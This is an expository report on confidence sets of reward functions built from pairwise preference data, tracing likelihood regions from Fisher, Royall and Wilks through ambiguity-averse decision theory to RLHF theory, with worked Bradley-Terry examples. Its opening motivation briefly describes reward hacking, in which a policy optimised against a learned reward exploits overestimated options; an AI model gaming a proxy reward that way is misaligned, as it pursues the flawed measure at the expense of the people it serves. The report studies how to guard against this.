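# Confidence sets over reward functions: keeping every reward whose likelihood on preference data is close to the maximum

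## Comparisons, reward models and the likelihood region

A reward function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Developers of language models and other learning systems rarely know how to write such a function down, so they estimate it from preference data, which consists of pairs of options labeled to show which one a person preferred. The usual estimate is the single function that fits the labels best. A confidence set instead contains every reward function, within some class, that fits the labels nearly as well as the best one does. A number called the tolerance sets how much worse the fit can be.

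People want a set because the best-fitting reward may be badly wrong about options that appear in few comparisons or none. A policy (a rule, possibly random, for choosing options) optimised against that reward tends to settle on options whose rewards are overestimated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) discusses this failure as reward hacking, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) discusses it as over-optimisation of an imperfect proxy.

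### Preference data and the Bradley-Terry model

PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people in 75 countries judged answers from 21 language models. Liu and colleagues use one of its records as a running example. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a caution that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. As preference data, the record contains only the prompt, the two answers and a label for which one was preferred, with no measure of how much better it was.

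Getting from labels to rewards takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Under this model the probability that a person prefers option A to option B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

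P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and differences of 1, 2 and 3 give 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. Each additional unit of reward for A multiplies the odds of preferring A by e, about 2.72, so the scale of the rewards has a definite meaning. The model allows for noise in that people sometimes prefer the worse option, though less often as the gap widens. It also assumes a single consistent ranking. As Fang and colleagues point out, no assignment of rewards can reproduce a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

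Comparisons leave part of the reward function undetermined because the formula uses only differences in reward. If a constant c is added to every reward, the difference becomes (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c), which still equals r(A) − r(B). Every label keeps the same probability, so no amount of data can separate r from r + c. With language models the ambiguity is wider, because the person compares two answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, includes a proof that adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The data therefore cannot show whether the answers to one prompt are better on the whole than the answers to another. Statisticians usually fix the constants by convention, requiring the rewards to sum to zero or setting the reward of one chosen option to zero.

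### The log-likelihood and the best fit

Suppose there are n comparisons, and write w_i for the option the person preferred in the i-th comparison and l_i for the other one. The log-likelihood of a reward function r is

L(r) = Σ log σ(r(w_i) − r(l_i)), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that r assigns to the label the person chose. We add the terms because the model assumes the comparisons are independent, so their probabilities multiply. No term can exceed zero. A term is about −0.05 if r puts the preferred option 3 units ahead, and about −3.05 if r puts it 3 units behind.

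The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the reward function r̂ in the allowed class with the highest log-likelihood. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the options, finding r̂ is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the options' features. For language models, the class is much larger. Developers build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusting the parameters step by step to raise L.

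Liu and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by n. This doesn't change the MLE, but it matters for the tolerance, which in this report always applies to the total log-likelihood. A shortfall of 2 in the total over 10,000 comparisons is only 0.0002 per comparison.

### The plausible set

Let ζ, the tolerance, be a number that is zero or more. The plausible set is

{ r in the class : L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ }.

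Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition for a fixed collection of comparisons and call ζ a slackness parameter. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, rebuild the same set each round as a learner chooses which pairs to compare next. They write it in terms of the log-loss, which is the negative log-likelihood, and explicitly assume that the true reward belongs to the class. Without this assumption, called realizability, it makes little sense to ask whether the set contains the true reward.

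Taking exponentials of both sides gives the equivalent condition that the likelihood of r is at least e^(−ζ) times the likelihood of r̂. The likelihood of r divided by that of r̂ is the relative likelihood of r. A tolerance of 1 keeps every reward function under which the observed labels were at least 37% as probable as under the best fit. A tolerance of 1.92 lowers this threshold to 15%, and a tolerance of 3 lowers it to 5%. At ζ = 0 the set contains only the MLE and any reward functions that tie with it, and raising ζ can only add members.

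These percentages are ratios of likelihoods, not the chance that a given reward is the true one. Lecture notes from Duke University define the same kind of set by fixing the ratio directly. For 8 successes in 10 trials and a ratio of 10%, which corresponds to ζ = 2.30, the set contains success probabilities from 0.47 to 0.97. The notes describe these as the values that the data support at least 10% as well as the best one, and add that the set has no probabilistic interpretation. Coverage, the probability over repeated data sets that the plausible set contains the true reward, needs a separate argument that justifies the particular ζ.

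Because the tolerance ζ applies to the total, a reward function can match the best fit on nearly every pair and fall short by all of ζ on one. An option that appears in no comparison contributes no term to L, so its reward can take any value the class allows without changing L. The plausible set is therefore narrow in directions where people made many comparisons and wide where they made few. A single fitted reward model does not show where the set is narrow or wide.

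### Seven preferences out of ten

The smallest useful example has two options and ten comparisons, with A preferred in seven of them. Only the difference Δ = r(A) − r(B) matters, and

L(Δ) = 7 log σ(Δ) + 3 log σ(−Δ) = 7Δ − 10 log(1 + e^Δ).

*15.14 Additional reading*, teaching notes from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, derives the same expression for any k successes in n trials. The slope of L, 7 − 10σ(Δ), is zero where σ(Δ) = 0.7, so the MLE is Δ̂ = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The log-likelihood there is 7 ln 0.7 + 3 ln 0.3 ≈ −6.11.

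A reward function that scores the two options equally has Δ = 0 and gives every label probability one half, so its log-likelihood is 10 ln 0.5 ≈ −6.93. This is 0.82 below the maximum, which makes the labels 44% as probable as under the best fit. If the tolerance ζ is below 0.82, every reward function in the plausible set ranks A above B. Once ζ exceeds 0.82, the set also contains reward functions that score the options equally and some that rank B slightly higher.

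A common choice is ζ = 1.92, which gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for a single unknown number. The ends of the set are the two solutions of 7Δ − 10 log(1 + e^Δ) = −8.03, which are about −0.43 and 2.38. With only ten comparisons, the probability of preferring A could therefore be anywhere from 39% to 92%. The set extends 1.53 above the estimate but only 1.28 below it, because the logistic curve flattens as preferences approach certainty. The longer move upwards changes the choice probability by 22 percentage points, compared with 31 for the shorter move downwards.

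With 70 preferences for A out of 100, the proportion and therefore the MLE stay the same, but every log-likelihood is ten times as large. The log-likelihood of indifference is now 8.23 below the maximum, which makes the labels about 3,700 times less probable than under the best fit. At ζ = 1.92 the plausible differences run from 0.43 to 1.29, which correspond to choice probabilities of 61% to 78%, and every member of the set ranks A first. The width has fallen from 2.81 to 0.86, close to the factor of √10 expected from ten times the data. Montana State University's *Lecture 03 R code* uses the same drop of 1.92 and finds a similar narrowing, from probabilities of 0.30 to 0.85 with 6 successes in 10 to probabilities of 0.50 to 0.69 with 60 in 100.

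### Unanimous data

If A wins all ten comparisons, the log-likelihood is −10 log(1 + e^(−Δ)). This increases towards zero as Δ grows but never reaches it, so the MLE is infinite. The plausible set is still well defined if we take the limit, zero, as the maximum. At ζ = 1.92, it contains every Δ from 1.55 upwards, which corresponds to the person preferring A at least 83% of the time.

| Preferences for A | Best-fitting difference | Cost of indifference | Plausible differences at ζ = 1.92 |
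|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.43 to 2.38 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 8.23 | 0.43 to 1.29 |
| 10 of 10 | infinite | 6.93 | 1.55 and above |

Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, treats the same situation for success probabilities and extends the likelihood interval to the boundary. Without a correction, the usual interval, an estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, has zero width on that scale when the data are unanimous. This favours the likelihood construction, since reward learning often produces unanimous data. Fang and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that gives the exact condition for a finite MLE when each option has its own free reward: however the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten some option in the other. An option that appears in only one comparison violates this condition whether it wins or loses.

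Theorists usually restore an upper end by bounding the rewards. Zhan and colleagues take the true reward to lie between 0 and a known r_max, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues confine every reward in the class to an interval from −S to S. If rewards must lie between 0 and 3, the largest possible difference is 3. In the ten-out-of-ten case, the best attainable log-likelihood is then −0.49, and the plausible set at ζ = 1.92 runs from 1.30 to 3. The lower end falls from 1.55 because the benchmark is now the best reward in the class, which fits slightly worse than the unbounded optimum. The upper end comes entirely from the assumed bound, so a different bound would give a different set from the same ten labels.

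*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a three-option example in which an infinite reward estimate can lead a policy to choose a worse option. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. Option 1 wins that single comparison with probability 0.73, and its fitted reward is then infinitely far above option 3's. If option 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, the order is reversed and a policy optimised against the fit chooses option 3, whose true reward is 0.

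The plausible set is much less sensitive to the one unlucky label. At ζ = 1.92, and with no bound on the rewards, the label excludes only reward functions that put option 1 more than 1.76 above option 3. At the true gap of 1, the label lowers the log-likelihood by 1.31, so the true reward function stays in the set as long as its log-likelihood on the other thousand comparisons is within 0.61 of the maximum. If those thousand come out in their expected proportion, option 1 leads option 2 by at least about 0.86 under every reward function in the set, and option 3 trails option 2 by about 0.76 under some of them. Someone who judged each option by the reward function least favourable to it would therefore choose option 1.

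## Likelihood regions and cautious choice before reward learning, 1920s to 2000s

The definition of the plausible set does not fix the tolerance ζ, and the examples so far used 1.92 mostly because it is customary. Statisticians and economists disagreed about the right value long before anyone built such sets from preference data. They had different aims, which lead to different tolerances. Some wanted to describe the evidence in one dataset, some wanted a known probability that the set contains the true value, and some wanted a basis for cautious decisions.

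### A fixed likelihood ratio

R. A. Fisher proposed the likelihood function in 1922 as a measure of the relative plausibility of different parameter values, and suggested reading a range of plausible values directly from it. The philosopher Ian Hacking named the underlying principle the law of likelihood in 1965. Under this law, data support hypothesis H1 over hypothesis H0 exactly when H1 gives those data the higher probability, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a critic of the law, explains in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014). On many accounts, the ratio of the two probabilities also measures the strength of the support.

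A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall based an approach to statistics on this law. Royall used an urn to interpret the ratios. Suppose the urn holds either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black, and someone draws several balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. Three white balls in a row are eight times as probable if all the balls are white, and five in a row are 32 times as probable. Royall took 8 as a benchmark for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. The corresponding tolerances are ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and ln 32 ≈ 3.47. On this view, a reward function outside the plausible set at ζ = 2.08 has weak support, whatever the number of comparisons or the size of the class.

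A likelihood region set by a fixed ratio does not depend on how the researcher decided when to stop collecting data. Suppose a person prefers A to B in 9 of 12 comparisons. The likelihood ratios are the same whether the researcher planned 12 comparisons or continued until B had won three times. The p-value in a significance test differs, however. If the person is actually indifferent, the probability of a result at least this favourable to A is 7.3% under the first design and 3.3% under the second. Supporters of the law of likelihood think this difference is a mistake, since the labels are identical.

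The fixed ratio also gives a modest guarantee. If a rival reward function r′ is chosen before anyone sees the labels, its likelihood divided by that of the true reward function r* averages at most 1 over the data sets that r* could produce. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 8 no more than 12.5% of the time, so r′ is at least 8 times as likely as r* in at most 12.5% of data sets. Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins built sequential tests on the same fact.

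Mayo's main complaint in *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) is that comparing the likelihoods of two hypotheses gives no evidence for or against either one by itself. Royall accepted this and held that observations cannot validly be interpreted as evidence about a single hypothesis. Because the plausible set is also based on comparing likelihoods, it always contains the best fit, or functions close to it, even when every reward function in the class fits badly.

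Mayo also objects that proponents generally restrict the law to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to the data. A complete reward function is a simple hypothesis, because the Bradley-Terry model turns it into a probability for every label. But the claim "A is better than B" covers every positive reward difference, so it isn't simple. Comparing it with its opposite requires a further rule, such as using the best-fitting reward difference on each side.

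Hacking himself came to doubt in 1972 that a given likelihood ratio means the same thing in different problems. Vieland (2016), in *Measurement of Statistical Evidence*, agrees but argues that a suitable calibration can fix this. The problem is serious for rewards. If a person compares ten separate pairs of options once each and is indifferent within every pair, the best fit with unrestricted rewards makes all ten observed labels practically certain, while the true reward function gives them a probability of 1 in 1,024. The true reward function's log-likelihood is then 6.93 below the maximum whatever the labels are, so the plausible set at ζ = 2.08 never contains it. The guarantee about rivals does not help, because the researcher picks the best fit after seeing the labels.

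A defender can reply that the law of likelihood only ranks hypotheses by how strongly the evidence supports them, and that whether to believe the best-fitting one also depends on its prior probability. This reply saves the law, but it means that the set of rewards with at least 1/8 of the maximum likelihood is not, in general, guaranteed to contain the true reward.

### Wilks's theorem and the number of parameters

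Samuel Wilks supplied the usual calibration in 1938. Suppose the class has d free parameters. For rewards without features these are the independent reward differences, so eleven options that comparisons link together have ten. Wilks's theorem is that, with enough data and under regularity conditions,

2 [L(r̂) − L(r*)] follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom.

With one parameter, the log-likelihood near its maximum looks like an upside-down parabola. The drop from the maximum to the log-likelihood at the true value is therefore about half the square of the estimate's error, with the error measured in standard errors. In a large sample that error is approximately a standard normal variable Z, so twice the drop is about Z². Z² exceeds 1.96² ≈ 3.84 in 5% of data sets, which corresponds to a drop of more than 1.92. With d parameters, twice the drop is approximately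 a sum of d such squares, which averages d. The log-likelihood of the true reward function is therefore about d/2 below the maximum on average, because each additional parameter lets the best fit match more of the noise.

| Free parameters | ζ for 95% coverage | Equivalent likelihood ratio | Coverage of a fixed ratio of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 1/6.8 | 96% |
| 2 | 3.00 | 1/20 | 87.5% |
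| 10 | 9.15 | about 1/9,400 | 6% |
| 100 | 62.2 | about 1/10²⁷ | practically zero |

The two approaches almost agree when there is only one parameter, which may be why the choice between them seems harmless in textbook examples. With a hundred parameters they cannot be reconciled, because coverage then requires keeping reward functions under which the labels were 10²⁷ times less probable than under the best fit, and no follower of Royall would call those reward functions well supported.

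The large tolerance is needed only to cover the whole reward function at once. Someone who cares about a single difference, r(A) − r(B), chosen in advance, can find its range in the plausible set by letting all the other rewards take whatever values fit best. Wilks's theorem then applies with one degree of freedom, however many other options there are. At ζ = 1.92, this range has about 95% coverage, even though the set almost never contains the whole true reward function when d is 100.

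The theorem is an approximation and can be noticeably inaccurate in small samples. For a person who is indifferent between two options, the set at ζ = 1.92 contains the truth in 89% of data sets with ten comparisons and in 94% with a hundred. *Plausibility functions and exact frequentist inference* (2012) avoids the approximation by calculating how each candidate's relative likelihood would vary if that candidate were true. A candidate stays unless its observed relative likelihood is among the lowest 5% of those values. When one option wins eight of ten comparisons, the 1.92 cut-off narrowly excludes indifference. The exact method keeps it, because a split at least as uneven as 8–2 occurs 11% of the time under indifference. The exact method requires a separate calculation for each candidate, and its tolerance varies from one candidate to the next.

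The parabola argument fails when the true value lies on the boundary of the allowed range, and more data do not fix this. Suppose the class allows only Δ ≥ 0 and the person is indifferent, so the true Δ is 0. In about half of all data sets B wins more often, so the best allowed fit is exactly Δ = 0 and the drop is zero. Coverage at ζ = 1.92 is therefore about 97.5%, and a tolerance of 1.35 would be enough for 95%.

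Unidentified parameters cause a different problem. An option that appears in no comparison adds a parameter to the count but no curvature to the log-likelihood. This problem is pervasive in neural networks, where many settings of the weights produce identical rewards, so the number of weights can't be used to estimate d. Setting d to the number of weights would give a network with a billion weights a tolerance of about 500 million. With n comparisons, the log-likelihood of a reward function that scores every option equally is at most 0.693n below the maximum, which is 6,931 for 10,000 comparisons. The confidence set would therefore include this reward function and could not rank any two options.

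The formula can also give too small a tolerance. Suppose a person compares a hundred separate pairs once each and is always indifferent. The log-likelihood of the true reward is then always 69.3 below the maximum. Wilks's theorem gives a tolerance of 62.2, so the nominal 95% set never contains the true reward. The theorem requires the information about each parameter to grow, but here every new comparison adds a new parameter. A wrong choice model also undermines the calibration.

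### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward functions chosen without using the labels, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior distribution. A 95% credible set holds 95% of the posterior probability, so the true reward is in the set with probability 95%, given the prior and the model. The coverage guarantee of a confidence set does not support that statement.

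The prior can matter a great deal when the data are thin or unanimous. If A wins all ten comparisons, a prior that treats every preference probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely gives a 95% posterior probability that the person prefers A at least 76% of the time. A prior that treats every reward difference as equally likely gives no posterior, because the total probability would be infinite. Both priors seem to express ignorance. The plausible set at ζ = 1.92 requires no prior and gives a lower limit of 83%.

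Credible sets can also depend on the scale. With seven wins in ten and a uniform prior on probabilities, the posterior density over probabilities peaks at 0.70, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.85. The same posterior, written as a density over reward differences, peaks at a difference of 0.69. A credible set of the highest-density values shifts with the peak, whereas the likelihood of a given reward function is the same on either scale. Cattaneo (2013), in *Likelihood decision functions*, requires this invariance. The requirement rules out Bayesian criteria whenever there are infinitely many parameter values, because no prior stays the same under every relabelling of them.

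Bayesians don't have to use highest-density sets, though. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) defends inferences that are both Bayesian and invariant, which rank parameter values by the ratio of posterior to prior probability. For a complete reward function, this ratio is proportional to the likelihood, so the resulting regions are plausible sets and the prior affects only the choice of ζ. In the seven-out-of-ten example with the uniform prior, the set at ζ = 1.92 contains about 96% of the posterior probability. For a fixed number of parameters, the tolerance for a 95% set approaches Wilks's value as the amount of data increases, so it is also larger for models with more parameters.

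### Maxmin expected utility and learning

Economists came to sets of hypotheses through choice. Daniel Ellsberg had shown in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with known proportions than on one with unknown proportions, whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn explains this. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, published in 1989, explain it with a closed and convex set C of probability distributions. The agent values an act f at

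J(f) = min over P in C of the expected utility of f under P,

and chooses the act with the highest such value. The agent who judged each of three options by its least favourable reward, in the example that ended the last section, was following the same rule.

The rule follows from axioms about preferences. Besides standard axioms such as transitivity and continuity, Gilboa and Schmeidler assume uncertainty aversion: an agent indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as much. They also assume certainty-independence, under which mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, never changes their ranking. Under these axioms, the agent's preferences determine C uniquely. The set therefore describes the agent, and the theory needs a further rule for handling new data.

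In *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating* (2017), Heyen describes the literature's two main rules for updating a set of priors. Full Bayesian updating keeps every prior and applies Bayes' rule to each, which corresponds to an unlimited tolerance. Pires axiomatised it in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002). Maximum-likelihood updating, which Gilboa and Schmeidler axiomatised in 1993, has a tolerance of zero because it keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability.

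In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) model an agent with a set of theories about how the data arose. After each observation, the agent keeps the theories whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the highest, where 0 < α ≤ 1. Setting α to 1 keeps only the theories with the highest likelihood, and lowering it can admit more. The agent then updates the theories it kept by Bayes' rule and judges each act by the worst case among them. If each theory assigns probability 1 to a single parameter value, the theories kept correspond to the plausible set with ζ = −ln α. The agent repeats the test on the whole history each time, so it can readmit a theory it rejected earlier.

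In this model, α is a trait of the agent, a willingness to reconsider old theories in the light of new data. Epstein and Schneider use α = 0.15 in their calculations because it matches a likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, which corresponds to Wilks's 1.92 after rounding. They acknowledge that they have no axioms for this rule, and defend it as a plausible account of how people think.

### A three-ball urn

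Heyen uses an urn with one black ball, one white ball and a third that is either black or white, so the share of black balls is 1/3 or 2/3. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and a bet pays 1 if the next ball is black. Each black draw is twice as probable under 2/3 as under 1/3, so after k black draws in a row, the theory that the share is 1/3 has a relative likelihood of 1/2^k.

If the agent starts with just these two theories, the tolerance determines when it discards "1/3". At ζ = 1.92, the cut-off is a relative likelihood of 0.147. The agent therefore keeps "1/3" after two black draws, when its relative likelihood is 0.25, and discards it after the third, when its relative likelihood is 0.125. The table gives the bet's worst-case value and its value for a Bayesian who started with even odds.

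| Black draws in a row | Bayesian, even prior | ζ = 0 | ζ = 1.92 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

An agent with unlimited tolerance never learns anything, while for an agent with zero tolerance a single draw is enough to settle its beliefs. In *Updating Confidence in Beliefs*, Hill (2019) treats both rules as special cases of a broader rule, in which agents first give up the beliefs they hold with least confidence. He argues that the broader rule avoids the trouble the other two have with complete ignorance.

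With the intermediate tolerance, the cautious agent values the bet at 0.67 after three black draws, which is oddly more than the Bayesian's 0.63. Heyen makes this the main objection to likelihood-based updating. In his version the agent starts with every possible probability for the colour of the third ball, and α is 4/5. A prior that puts weight ν on "1/3" gives a black draw the probability (2 − ν)/3. After one black draw the agent therefore keeps only priors with ν up to 0.4, and Bayes' rule reduces that weight to at most 1/4. The worst-case value of the bet rises from 0.33 before the draw to 0.58 after it, while the value for an urn whose third ball was settled by a fair coin rises from 0.50 to 0.56. So after seeing the same draw from both urns, an agent who dislikes ambiguity switches to preferring the ambiguous one.

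How damaging this is depends on the set-up. With Heyen's full range of priors and even odds as the comparison, the reversal requires α above 1/2, however long the run of black draws. This corresponds to a tolerance below 0.69, far stricter than the usual values. With only two rigid theories, the reversal can happen at any tolerance, because dropping one leaves the agent certain of the other. If the share of black could be any number from 0 to 1, the lower end of the plausible set at ζ = 1.92 would rise gradually, from 0.15 after one black draw to 0.38 after two and 0.53 after three. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would estimate the share at 0.67, 0.75 and 0.80 after the same draws. Rewards usually vary continuously, so the reversal is less of a worry for them, but it could still occur with a short list of candidate reward functions. An earlier version of the paper, Heyen (2014), offers two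 modifications of the rule that avoid the problem.

### What α does to an investor

Epstein and Schneider apply their rule to investors who learn about the average stock return from monthly US data beginning in 1926. With t months of data, an investor keeps every possible value of the true average within about 1.96σ/√t of the sample average, where σ is the monthly standard deviation. At an annual standard deviation of 19%, the range extends about 17 percentage points a year on either side of the sample average after five years of data, and 6 points after 35 years. An investor who looks only one period ahead buys stocks only if the lower end of the range is above the safe rate, and then invests as though the lower end were the true average.

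At α = 0.15, the cautious investor's share of wealth in stocks grows from 5.8% in December 1976 to 59.3% in December 2004. The corresponding Bayesian borrows to hold an average of 176% in stocks, with no upward trend. Epstein and Schneider find that a Bayesian could match the cautious investor's shares at both dates only by starting in 1926 nearly certain that stocks return less than the safe rate. That Bayesian would also have bet against stocks in every year before 1963, whereas the cautious investor held more than 20% in the early 1960s.

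Epstein and Schneider prove that all the beliefs that pass the test eventually concentrate on a single parameter value if there are finitely many values, that one fits best in the limit, and the initial priors don't neglect it. In that case α affects only how fast the beliefs converge. Ambiguity can remain about features that change from one observation to the next, which their agent does not try to learn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and non-vanishing ambiguity* disputes this convergence for a single fixed urn, citing experiments in which people's departures from expected utility persist, and replaces the test with one under which ambiguity need not vanish.

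### Plans that the agent later abandons

The older objection to worst-case choice is dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent makes a plan and later wants to do something else, though it has learned nothing unforeseen. This happens in the urn with two theories at ζ = 1.92. If the first three draws are all black, the agent may either bet on black again or take a sure 0.5. If they are not, it gets nothing. In advance, the worst theory for both plans is "1/3". Betting is worth (1/3)⁴ = 1/81 and the sure payment is worth (1/3)³ × 0.5 = 1/54, so the agent plans to take the payment. After three black draws only "2/3" remains, and the agent wants to bet because the bet is now worth 0.67, more than the sure 0.5.

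Epstein and Schneider avoid the conflict by valuing plans backwards, one draw at a time, using the theories the agent would hold at each point. The bet is then worth (1/3)³ × 2/3 = 2/81 in advance, which exceeds 1/54, so the plan and the later choice agree. But the calculation treats the urn as one-third black for the first three draws and two-thirds black for the fourth, which is impossible if the urn's contents are fixed.

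Some such drawback is unavoidable. Heyen summarises a line of results showing that no theory of ambiguity can combine dynamic consistency, indifference to branches of the decision that did not occur, and full generality about attitudes to ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider give up some generality, while others accept inconsistent plans or let the unrealised branches affect choices. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* describes agents who use maximum likelihood to revise a benchmark prior, within a set of plausible priors, so that their behaviour is as dynamically consistent as possible. The objection matters little when a learner builds one plausible set from a fixed collection of labels and makes one decision, but it matters more when the learner alternates between collecting comparisons and acting on them.

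### Cattaneo's decision rules

Statisticians also had a worst-case tradition. Wald's minimax rule minimises the largest expected loss over all parameter values. Cattaneo's *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (2013) argues that a decision must also use the information in the likelihood of the observed data, and studies two ways of doing so without a prior. One picks the decision that minimises the largest loss over all parameter values whose relative likelihood exceeds a threshold β. This is worst-case choice over the plausible set, with ζ = −ln β.

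The other rule has no cut-off. Cattaneo's *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions* (2005) multiplies the loss at each parameter value by its relative likelihood and minimises the largest product. An implausible value can still affect the decision, but only if its loss is large enough to offset its low likelihood. The 2013 version raises the relative likelihood to a power. With a very high power, this rule approaches the maximum-likelihood decision, as the cut-off rule does with a threshold close to 1. With a power or threshold near zero, the rules approach minimising the worst-case loss over all parameter values with nonzero likelihood.

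In the example with seven preferences out of ten, the loss is the reward given up by choosing the worse option. Over the plausible set at ζ = 1.92, choosing A loses at most 0.43 and choosing B at most 2.38. When each loss is weighted by the relative likelihood of its reward function, these maximums fall to 0.07 and 1.06. Both rules choose A, but the ratio between the two losses is larger under the weighted rule because the reward functions that favour B fit the labels poorly.

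Cattaneo also measures how well the rules perform over repeated samples. One case is estimating the mean of a normal distribution when the loss is nine times as large for an overestimate as for an equally large underestimate. The threshold rule with β = 1/2, a tolerance of 0.69, lowers the expected loss by a factor of 2.13 compared with the maximum-likelihood estimate. The factor is 2.21 for the weighted rule and 2.27 for the best estimate that shifts the sample mean by a constant.

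Under his formula, the threshold rule lowers the estimate by 0.8√(2ζ) standard errors, which puts the best tolerance ζ for this loss at about 1.28. The customary value, 1.92, does nearly as well, with a factor of 2.19. At 9.15, Wilks's value for ten parameters, the factor is only 1.17, and most of the benefit of caution is lost. If the loss from an overestimate were 99 times that from an underestimate, the best tolerance would rise to about 2.82.

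## The set is carried over to preference data, 2022 and 2023

Wilks's theorem needs a large sample and a class with few parameters. Researchers in reinforcement learning, who study how a learner can find a good policy by acting in an environment and receiving rewards, often have neither. In 2022, theorists in this field began to use likelihood regions whose tolerances they could justify for any number of observations and for very large classes. These regions contained models of the environment at first and reward functions a year later.

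### Optimistic maximum likelihood

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) studies environments that the learner sees only in part, as a robot with noisy sensors does. The learner has a class of candidate models, each of which assigns a probability to any sequence of observations. The paper's algorithm, optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE), keeps every model whose log-likelihood on the data so far is close to the maximum. It then finds the policy with the highest predicted reward under any of these models, and runs that policy to collect more data. The policy is good if the prediction was accurate, and otherwise the new observations lower the likelihood of the model that produced it.

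Liu and colleagues trace this kind of confidence set to a 1987 paper by Lai on repeated choices with yes-or-no rewards. They favor it because its construction does not depend on the structure of the problem. Earlier methods estimated the model's parameters directly and needed a different design when hidden states outnumbered possible observations. Finding the best policy is computationally intractable in general, even with a fully known model, so the result concerns how much data a learner needs and does not provide a practical program. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) extended the guarantee to many more environments, including some with infinitely many possible observations.

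Wang, Liu and Jin applied OMLE to preference data in 2023, in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, but mainly to learn the environment. Their set of reward functions uses squared errors instead of likelihoods. A person compares a new trajectory (one complete run of states and actions) with a fixed reference trajectory m times. The share of comparisons the new trajectory wins gives an estimated reward difference, so 70% would give ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85. The set contains the reward functions that stay close enough to all such estimates. When these functions give nearly the same value for a trajectory, the learner uses that value instead of asking a person to compare.

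This saves human effort, but it relies on m independent judgements of the same pair. When discussing longer rankings, Wang and colleagues say it is unlikely that one evaluator would rank repeated copies of two items independently. A likelihood region doesn't need repeated judgements, because every label contributes a term to the likelihood even if its pair occurs only once.

### Linear rewards and an ellipsoid

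Optimism works because the learner can test a high reward estimate and find out that it was wrong. A learner with a fixed set of comparisons can't run that test, so pessimism is more sensible. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (January 2023), Zhu, Jordan and Jiao worked this out for linear rewards, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), where s is a prompt, a is an answer, φ(s, a) is a list of d known features, and θ holds the d unknown weights. For a language model, the features could be the numbers that a pretrained network computes just before its last layer.

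Write x_i for the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison i, and Σ for the average of the matrices x_i x_iᵀ over the n comparisons. The matrix Σ records how often, and how strongly, the data tested each direction in the space of weights. The confidence set is an ellipsoid around the MLE θ̂:

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ + λI) (θ − θ̂) ≤ C² [ (d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

B bounds the length of θ, and C is a constant that Zhu and colleagues do not specify. The small positive number λ keeps the formula usable when the data leave some direction untested. The quantity γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences the class allows. The ellipsoid contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ.

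The proof compares the slope of the log-likelihood at the true weights with its curvature. The slope there is due only to noise, and its size per comparison, in suitable units, is about √(d/n). The log-likelihood curves downwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction the data cover, so its maximum is at most about √(d/n)/γ from the true weights.

The lemma and its proof use different values of γ. If L bounds the length of a feature vector, the lemma evaluates the slope at a reward difference of LB, while the proof evaluates it at 2LB. The proof is correct because two vectors of length L can differ by 2L. With L = √2 and B = 2, the correction makes the ellipsoid's radius about 15 times larger.

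When the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the lowest reward it allows for an option with features φ is the estimated reward minus the radius times the length of (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) φ, so there is no need to search over reward functions.

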